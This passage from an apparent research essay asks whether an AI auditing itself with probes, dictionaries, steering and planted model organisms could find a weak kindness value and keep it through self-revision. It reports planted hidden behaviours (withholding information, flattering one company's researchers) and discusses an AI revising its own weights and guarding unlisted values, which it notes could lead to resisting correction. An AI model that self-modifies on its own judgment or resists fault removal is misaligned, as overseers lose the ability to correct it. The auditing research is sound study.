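Linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations. In larger models, the probes' predictions accounted for the choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, a preference the researchers say it may deny if asked directly. But these were choices between hypothetical outcomes. When the questions were open-ended, even the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

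A probe that predicts a model's utilities may only be detecting each option's topic. If a model likes mathematics, for example, a probe that detects mathematics will predict its utilities well. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, designed several tests to rule this out. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear probe on each model. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe trained on a separate model's encoding of the text predicted the utilities less well.

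In one test, the researchers put a ten-sentence biography in the prompt and changed one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated by talks about AI or found them painfully dull. Of 50 tasks, the one that matched the edited sentence had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. In another test, Gemma's probe scored harmless tasks 4.5 points above harmful ones, but when the prompt gave the model an evil character, it scored the harmful ones 1.2 points higher. The probe on the text encoding did not reverse the ranking. Qwen's probe didn't fully reverse it either, although the gap narrowed.

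Gilg and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from the tokens describing the other. As they raised the strength from −6 to +6 per cent of the typical length of Gemma's activations, Gemma went from choosing the first task about 1 per cent of the time to choosing it about 99 per cent of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

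This result also supports the idea that weak kindness could lie in the part the tools miss. A vector 6 per cent as long as the activation accounts for only 0.36 per cent (0.06²) of the activation's squared length. Even good dictionaries leave far more than that unexplained, so a difference of this size could fall in the unexplained part and still decide nearly every choice. An auditor also can't compare raw magnitudes across models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steering at similar strengths changed the measured emotion by about 17 to 7,600 units, and much of the variation came from how unevenly each model's activations are spread over directions.

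The direction should not be treated as a model's list of values, for several reasons. Gilg and colleagues could not steer Qwen along it with the methods they tried. Several other probes at right angles to it also tracked the preferences. Steering along it also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent, so it seems to carry something as general as "favour this". And a probe trained on Qwen's default character was useless on a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be a sadist. If an AI's character changes once it no longer needs humans, a direction found in an earlier audit may no longer carry its preferences.

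Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found an even more general direction. They gave a Qwen model 175 statements about value questions, such as whether abortion should be legal. The main direction of variation in a middle layer captured 26 per cent of the variance across the statements and correlated with the model's verdicts at 0.89. Steering along it changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". The same direction separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. An auditor who found it could therefore tell that the model approved of something, but not whether it approved for anyone's sake.

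### What moves a model to give

The closest thing to a direct search for kindness is *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), which tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in the Dictator Game. In this game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. The model gave away 46 per cent on average, compared with about 28 per cent for people. It gave 49 per cent when the prompt called it a generous decision maker and 22 per cent when the prompt called it selfish.

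The researchers compared the model's activations under the two prompts, using existing sparse dictionaries for all 32 layers, and picked the 2,048 latents that differed most consistently. They then ran the generous prompt with some of those latents set to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 latents that were relatively more active on reasoning problems reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 327 that were more active on quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, reduced it by 1.0 points, and replacing a random set of similar size reduced it by 0.6 points.

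Latents that promote words such as "split", "equal" or "zero" substantially affected how much the model gave, while latents for sentiment words such as "sad" or "fun" had little effect. An auditor who searched for warm feelings would have found real features that barely changed the model's giving.

Existing dictionaries therefore do contain latents that can change how generously a model behaves. The effect also appeared outside the original game. When Zhang and colleagues steered the model in a game where it could entrust money to another player, its average investment rose from 16 to 43 per cent of its funds, or fell to 3 per cent when they steered in the opposite direction. Steering barely changed its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so the effect wasn't just a general shift in numbers. But the researchers found the latents by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so the latents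 may represent an instruction more than a value. The experiment doesn't show whether the model gives 46 per cent without instructions because of these latents or because of a habit of splitting things evenly.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, took a simpler approach with Qwen 2.5-7B. They averaged the difference in activations between altruistic and selfish answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then added the resulting vector during the game. Giving rose from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Steering toward selfishness had a weak and erratic effect, and at high strengths it increased giving, so the model may not represent selfishness simply as the reverse of altruism.

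Steering also changed what another model said more than what it did. In a game about making amends for a loss, the strongest steering tripled the model's ratings of its own altruism and raised the amount it offered by half. An audit should measure what the model does with the money and ignore how warmly it explains itself. Sun and Zhang also found partly separate directions for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects from others, which an auditor could easily confuse.

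### Counting changed choices

To test whether a candidate direction affects the model's choices, the auditor gives the model many decisions twice, once with the model unchanged and once with the direction ablated, and compares how often it picks the kind option. The safest way to ablate a direction is to set the activation's component along it to that component's average on neutral text, because this keeps the activation close to its normal range.

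The standard error of a share p measured over n independent choices is √(p(1 − p)/n), as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out in a guide to the statistics of testing language models. A difference between two shares is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that test, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still. The number of choices needed in each arm is then

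n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If kindness raises the share of kind choices from 50 to 51 per cent, detecting the shift requires about 39,000 choices per arm (7.85 × 0.5 / 0.01²). Detecting a shift a tenth as large, from 50 to 50.1 per cent, requires a hundred times as many, or 3.9 million.

The auditor can easily produce that many choices by paraphrasing, but six versions of one scenario don't count as six independent scenarios. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that ignoring such groups made standard errors a third of what they should have been. The auditor would need nine times as much data to make up for a standard error three times as large.

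A better way to reduce the sample size is to read the probability of each answer instead of sampling answers. If the model answers with one token, the auditor can compare each option's probability before and after the ablation in the same scenario. Suppose the change in probability varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting an average change of 1 point then takes 7.85 × 5², or about 200 scenarios, instead of 39,000 choices per arm.

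This method only works if the model answers without reasoning first, and reasoning can change the result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. As the harmful share grew, the model's internal readings moved steadily. Even when three-quarters of the training set was harmful, the model's answers after reasoning did not differ detectably from those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers shifted steadily too. Reasoning could hide a slight kindness in the same way, or the kindness could appear only when the model reasons, so an auditor should test the model with reasoning on and off.

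The intervention can also change choices by damaging the model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. An auditor should therefore compare the candidate direction with random directions of the same size and include decisions unrelated to kindness, like the arithmetic puzzles in the experiment on giving.

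The direction that best detects a value may also be the wrong one to intervene on. In the background section's example, adding the trained probe's direction to an activation would add a mention of a dog instead of concern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between the best probe and the difference between class averages, keeping the side effect on unrelated text the same for each. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best probe was never the best direction for steering. The best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages. An auditor who sees no effect along the probe's direction should try that difference before concluding anything.

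### Choices in which kindness is almost free

An expensive choice will rarely reveal a weak kindness. To put numbers on this, let v be how much the model values the kind outcome, c what it costs and T the noise in its choices, all in the same units. A common model of noisy choice gives

P(kind) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − c)/T))

A shift from 50 to 51 per cent when kindness requires no sacrifice corresponds to v = 0.04T. The table shows the effect of the same slight kindness as the required sacrifice grows.

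| Cost of the kind option | Kind choices without the kindness | Kind choices with it | Choices needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 39,000 |
| 3T | 4.74% | 4.93% | 213,000 |
| 10T | 0.00454% | 0.00473% | 212 million |

For small v, the shift is about p(1 − p)v/T, and the number of choices per arm is roughly

n ≈ 15.7 / (p(1 − p)(v/T)²)

which is smallest when p is one half. What matters is therefore an even balance, and a cost of zero provides it only if the model is otherwise indifferent. Current assistants have a strong habit of choosing whatever sounds caring. If that habit already leads a model to pick the free kind option 99 per cent of the time, detecting an extra 0.04T takes about a million choices. The auditor would do better to raise the cost until the model is evenly split, although an effect found there could still come from the habit unless the ablation leaves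 the habit alone.

Noise limits how weak a value repeated trials can detect. If v is a millionth of T, even a perfectly balanced choice would need 63 trillion repetitions per arm, and at a trillionth it would need about 6 × 10²⁵. Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't solve this. Miller advises against it because it can turn randomness within each question into larger differences between questions. In a model with no randomness, a kindness of 0.04 would change the choice only when everything else favoured the unkind option by less than 0.04, and few scenarios are that finely balanced.

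Reading probabilities directly avoids sampling noise but not rounding error. In bfloat16, scores between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, while this kindness changes the difference between the two options' scores by only 0.04, so the auditor would have to compute the scores in a more precise format.

Amplifying the pull is more promising. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that a preference's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), change roughly in proportion to the strength of steering until the activations leave their normal range. The auditor could measure how much the patients, compared with an empty warehouse, shift the activations along the candidate direction, and multiply that shift by 25. The log-odds would then change by 1 instead of 0.04, the share of kind choices would rise from 50 to 73 per cent, and 66 choices per arm would be enough.

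Amplification works well for a faint value, because a 25-fold increase might raise its strength from 0.1 to 2.5, which is still within the normal range. It works much less well for a lightly weighted value, because the same increase would raise a feature that already has a strength of 3 to 75. The auditor also has to amplify a difference that the model produced itself, because adding a large enough altruism vector can make a model give money away whether or not it cared before.

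An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that a value is absent either, because other directions may carry the same preference, as the directions from additional probes did in Gemma. For weak kindness, gradients may be the best guide to which parts of the network to test, as they were for the hidden rules in *Pando*.

The concept of kindness is therefore unlikely to be in the residue of a model trained on human text. The kindness Christiano describes is more likely to be lightly weighted, conditional or both, and a better dictionary would not help in either case. A separate faint feature is still possible, and it is worth looking for because a 6 per cent change in an activation can reverse a choice. The table shows which tools could find each kind of weak value.

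| How the value is weak | Tools that could find it | Tools likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | A probe with well-chosen examples; a dictionary trained on chosen text; a natural language autoencoder on the right tokens | A general dictionary, unless it is very large; a natural language autoencoder on random tokens; self-report, if training has barely exercised the value |
| Faint | A probe with closely matched pairs and very many examples; amplification, once the direction is known | Dictionaries with a sparsity penalty; natural language autoencoders; self-report |
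| Lightly weighted | Gradients, to suggest where to look; ablation in evenly balanced choices, down to the limit set by noise | Dictionaries, probes and natural language autoencoders, which can find the concept but not its weight; self-report, whose error is larger than the weight |
| Conditional | Any of the tools above, but only if the auditor can stage the circumstances convincingly | Every tool that reads activations from ordinary use; ablation and steering in ordinary choices; probably self-report |

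## Judging an empty search, and preserving what it could not see

An AI might question itself, train dictionaries and probes, translate its activations into words, and test its choices, yet find no sign of kindness. How strongly this suggests that it has none depends on how likely the search was to find a slight kindness if there was one.

### What silence rules out

The simplest case is a detector that the auditor already knows to work, such as a probe that caught the value reliably in tests. If the value's feature fires on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no firing on n independent inputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

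p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so after n silent inputs the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the firing frequency is below about 3/n. After 300 million silent inputs, the limit is one in a hundred million.

In practice the limit is usually weaker. Tokens from the same conversation share a topic, so 300 million tokens from 300,000 conversations are closer to 300,000 independent inputs. The auditor could conclude only that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 evokes the value. If the detector catches only a share s of firings, the limit rises to 3/(sn), or twenty times higher at s = 0.05. The limit also applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled, so it doesn't cover a conditional value whose trigger is absent from those inputs.

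With s at zero there is no limit at all, and an auditor who searches with a dictionary may be in this position without realising it, because the dictionary may have no latent for the value. Let w be the probability that it has a working one. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has the value and that it fires often enough for a working latent to catch it. After silence on a very large sample,

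P(value | silence) = π(1 − w) / (1 − πw)

The best dictionary design in Korznikov and colleagues' simulations recovered 43 per cent of the features. If w is 0.43, an auditor who initially thought the value 50 per cent likely should still think it 36 per cent likely after an empty search. The other designs recovered about 8 per cent, and a w of 0.08 leaves the probability at 48 per cent. Searching more data wouldn't lower either probability, because a latent missing from the dictionary can't activate on any input.

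High variance explained also doesn't show that a dictionary has captured every weak feature. Suppose a dictionary explains 70 per cent of the variance, and a feature that is uncorrelated with the others carries a ten-millionth of it. The unexplained 30 per cent could contain 0.3/10⁻⁷, or three million, such features. In the background section's example, a feature as strong as the French one would carry about this much variance if it fired on one token in ten million, and the faint concern would carry about as much if it fired on about one token in ten thousand. A dictionary that explained 99 per cent of the variance could still miss 100,000 such features. To rule out missing even one, it would have to explain more than 99.99999 per cent. Even near-perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the dictionary had found the right directions, because Plascencia's simulations showed that a dictionary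 can reconstruct activations almost perfectly with the wrong ones.

### Planting a value of known strength

The auditor can estimate w by repeating the audit on a model known to have a weak value. Airports test their screening similarly, by sending dummy weapons through the scanners and counting how many the staff catch. The auditor trains a weak value into a copy of the model, then runs the whole audit again with the same tools, the same amount of text and an investigator who doesn't know what the value is. This includes training a new dictionary, because the old one could not have learned the planted feature.

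The planted value should resemble but not match the one in question. Planting kindness toward people in general and then finding it would prove little, because the copy may already have some. A slight concern that beekeepers get what they want would work better, because the original model is unlikely to have it.

The auditor has to control strength and frequency separately. Strength can be defined as the shift in the log-odds of a choice, as in the previous section, where a shift of 0.04 moved an evenly balanced choice from 50 to 51 per cent. Frequency depends on what evokes the value, so concern for beekeepers in general comes up more often than concern for beekeepers who are moving house.

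One way to plant such a weak value is to train the copy on choices that favour the beekeeper 51 per cent of the time. But 51 per cent only stands out reliably from 50 after about 20,000 choices, so the training set would have to be at least that large. It may be easier to plant a strong value and then weaken it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, average the weights of the original model, W₀, with those of the trained one, W₁:

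W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

They do this to make model organisms more natural, but an auditor could also use q to set a value's strength. That strength doesn't change in proportion to q, so the auditor has to measure it at each setting. One of their models, which had learned to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, gave the biased answer in 72 per cent of relevant cases at q = 1. The rate stayed between 72 and 76 per cent as they lowered q to 0.8, and fell below their threshold for a successfully planted bias only at 0.6 and lower. Lowering q also shrinks everything the training added, so it is better at imitating a value the network represents faintly than one it represents clearly but gives little weight.

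The auditor can then chart how often the audit succeeds at each strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds the value in 19 of 20 copies at strength 1, in 12 of 20 at 0.3 and in 1 of 20 at 0.1. These shares serve as w. If the auditor starts out 50 per cent confident that the original model has a similar value, an empty search lowers that confidence to 5 per cent for a value of strength 1, 29 per cent for 0.3 and 49 per cent for 0.1. An empty search would be practically no evidence against a kindness of strength 0.04.

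Twenty copies are too few to claim that an audit misses fewer than 5 per cent of values at a given strength. The 3/n rule applies to misses as well, so the auditor would need about 60 successes in a row. The auditor should also include some copies with nothing planted, to measure how often the investigator reports a fondness for beekeepers that isn't there.

### How the planting method changes the result

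A chart made with one training method may not hold for another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An auditing agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations demonstrating the behaviour and had tougher training against confessing.

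One of the planted behaviours was a strong concern for animal welfare, which led models to withhold information from users who might harm animals. The agent found it in 60 of 64 runs by chatting alone, but in only 37 when it could also read summaries of conversations from a separate auditing tool. It tended to rely on the summaries and explore less, so a control has to test the investigator along with the tools.

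The behavior in the collection closest to a conditional value was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Chatting with the models rarely exposed it, and no tool that reads or alters activations helped. With a tool that makes the model write the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some of these models. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue. But the model's training data had included such users. A kindness that arose as a side effect of other training may have left no such clue.

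The harder models in these comparisons may simply have displayed their behaviour less. To control for this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by seven methods. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then trained "students", models from a different family that learned the quirk only from another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the original models and 16.3 per cent in the students.

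Some methods hid the quirk even better. The oracles succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time when the researchers worked the quirk into the developers' original preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They succeeded 6 per cent of the time with students of models that had received separate preference training afterwards. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which researchers often do to make a quirk less conspicuous, had no consistent effect.

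Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the fine-tuned model that its student models don't inherit. Kindness that a model absorbed from human writing would presumably lack those traces too. A control that uses ordinary fine-tuning could therefore make an audit look far more sensitive than it is.

The tools also did best when they could compare a model with its version from before the planting. An AI looking for a kindness it has had since early training may have no such version. In that case, the auditor should withhold the unplanted copy from the investigator during the control.

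None of this yet gives the chart an auditor needs, because Szablewski and colleagues kept each quirk at roughly one strength. They propose training each quirk at several strengths as future work.

Planting a value can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues re-examined some of the models from *Pando* and could easily tell those models' written reasoning from the original model's. Retraining the models with preference pairs repaired much of the damage.

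The evidence is mixed on whether less damaged models are harder to audit. Wang and colleagues tested 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last and lists the words it scores highest. The lens revealed the quirks better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Among the medical biases they planted themselves, a racial bias was easier to see with the Jacobian lens in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), while a gender bias was harder to see in models that were better at chatting (−0.40).

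An auditor therefore can't correct for an unrealistic control by subtracting a fixed amount. A cautious auditor would plant several values by several methods and rely on the chart with the lowest detection rates.

### A planted compassion after further training

An audit of a planted value shows whether tools can find it, but an AI planning a revision also needs to know whether a value would last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether compassion for animals would last. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as a normal part of competent decisions. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about situations involving animals.

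The copy trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent, and the other copy scored 40.4 per cent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points (not significant) |

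The advantage from the documents had disappeared after 5,000 examples. This doesn't prove that the compassion was gone, because the comparison copy had also learned from compassionate material. Ordinary training can also raise scores by making a model better at answering questions.

In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared models trained on the animal documents with models trained on documents about urban density. The first group showed more compassion toward humans, whom the animal documents never mentioned, and a significant difference remained after ordinary training.

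The results have other limitations. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, nobody had checked the grading model against human experts, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The scores also measure what a model writes about compassion, which may differ from what the model would give up to act compassionately.

Still, if 2,500 unrelated examples can erase most of a deliberately planted lead, training that has nothing to do with kindness could erase a slight kindness. Training changes weights that many features share, so it can damage a value even if it doesn't select against it.

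### Protecting a value that is not on the list

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) makes the well-known argument that an advanced AI would try to prevent such a loss. A system that wrongly changed the internal description of its goals might later act against its present goals. Judged by those present goals, this would be a disaster, so the system has reason to study any modification carefully before making it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) applies the argument to a system whose goal is good chess, which should resist a change of goal that would make it play less.

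The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, limits it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, since any sensible agent revises its plans as it learns more. If U measures what the agent values now, and U′ is some other set of goals, then usually

E[U | its future self pursues U] > E[U | its future self pursues U′]

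because a future self that still pursues U will usually achieve more of it.

The argument has a gap when the agent doesn't fully know U. In that case, U = K + M, where K contains the values it has identified and M contains the ones it has missed. The agent can include only K in its calculation, so a revision that keeps K and destroys M looks perfect to it.

Omohundro expects self-improving systems to work on their self-knowledge. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess player that also wants to play checkers and has to decide how to weigh the two. But an AI can make that decision only once it has noticed that it wants both. Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are.

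He also describes a case in which an agent might discard a value it knows about. If storing part of its utility function takes a lot of resources relative to the chance that this part will ever make a difference, the agent has a reason to delete it. For a kindness that might matter only once, the agent has to weigh that chance against the stakes, and a direction with 4,096 numbers of two bytes each takes up only 8 kilobytes. An agent is probably more likely to lose its kindness because it doesn't know the kindness is there than because of the space it takes up.

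What happens to an unlisted value depends on how the AI revises itself. If it rebuilds itself from the values it has identified, for example by training a new network to pursue K, the old network's unlisted values won't be carried over. A new network trained on human text might develop a slight kindness of its own, but only by luck, and that kindness might differ from the old network's.

Another approach is to change as little as possible. If θ₀ stands for the old weights and L for the loss on whatever the revision should improve, the AI can choose new weights θ that minimise

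L(θ) + μ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where a larger μ keeps the new weights closer to the old ones. It could also make the revision freely and then average the new weights with the old, as Wang and colleagues do. Either way, the unexplained parts of the network are largely carried over without anyone having to identify them.

However, a change that is small for the network as a whole can be large for a weak value. Suppose a revision shifts the log-odds of the kind choice by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation τ. A kindness of strength 0.04 then still points in the kind direction with probability

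Φ(0.04/τ)

which is 84 per cent at τ = 0.04 and 54 per cent at τ = 0.4, little better than a coin toss. A value of strength 3 would be safe in both cases. Small changes also accumulate. One revision with τ = 0.01 would almost certainly leave the kindness pointing the right way, but after a hundred independent ones the probability falls to 66 per cent.

The AI could instead give the old and new versions the same choices and look for differences. This can reveal the loss of a value that nobody has named, as long as some of the choices evoke it. If both versions choose the same way in n independent scenarios, the revision probably changes the choice in less than about 3/n of such scenarios. Comparing the probabilities of the answers would also reveal smaller shifts. Here the AI has an earlier version of itself for comparison, and Szablewski and colleagues' tools did best under that condition.

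Testing will still miss a conditional value if the AI can't recreate the circumstances in which it applies. The results can also be hard to interpret, because a useful revision deliberately changes many choices. If the new version plans deliveries better but also drives past hospitals slightly more often at night, the AI has to decide whether the route change is part of the improvement or the loss of a concern it never listed.

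Testing works best with small changes, since fewer choices will differ and the AI can examine each difference more closely. The AI should also keep the old weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. But a version that has lost its kindness may see no reason to restore it, so before changing itself, the AI would need to arrange for someone to check the archive.

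### Whether the unexplained part is worth keeping

One objection to keeping what the tools can't explain is that much of it may be error. A cautious revision would preserve a slight kindness, but it would also preserve false associations, prejudices, and preferences such as GPT-4o's preference for Japanese lives over American ones. The AI might regard all of this as noise, including the kindness, and prefer a tidier set of goals.

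An AI with incomplete self-knowledge should treat its list as evidence about its values, not as their definition. A person clearing out a relative's house may keep a tin of unlabelled keys for a while. Most of the keys probably open nothing, but the tin takes up little space, and nobody can tell which key fits a deposit box until the box turns up.

Let r be the probability that an unexplained part of the network contains a real value, V the loss from deleting that value, and E the cost of keeping the part if it is only an error. Keeping it is better when

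rV > (1 − r)E

With r at 1 per cent, V must be more than 99 times E. That ratio is plausible for a harmless quirk but not for a fault that makes the AI give dangerous medical advice. The AI can also remove an error once someone has identified it, in which case E includes only the harm done before then. Deleting a value may be permanent, particularly if the new version doesn't miss it.

The reply persuades only an AI that cares about values it hasn't identified. An AI that defines its goals as whatever is on its list has no reason to accept the reply. Bostrom mentions the opposite possibility, an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by certain values, such as compassion. Such an agent might look for a slight kindness in itself to strengthen.

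The argument also doesn't favour kindness in particular. From the AI's point of view, unlisted spite and unlisted kindness are equally its own, so caution would preserve both. People who want the kindness to survive need another reason to think the unexplained part is more kind than spiteful, such as Christiano's point that the models learn from humans, who are somewhat kind. They also need to be able to correct the AI if it isn't kind. An AI that treated every unexplained part of itself as a value to defend would have a reason to resist having its faults removed.
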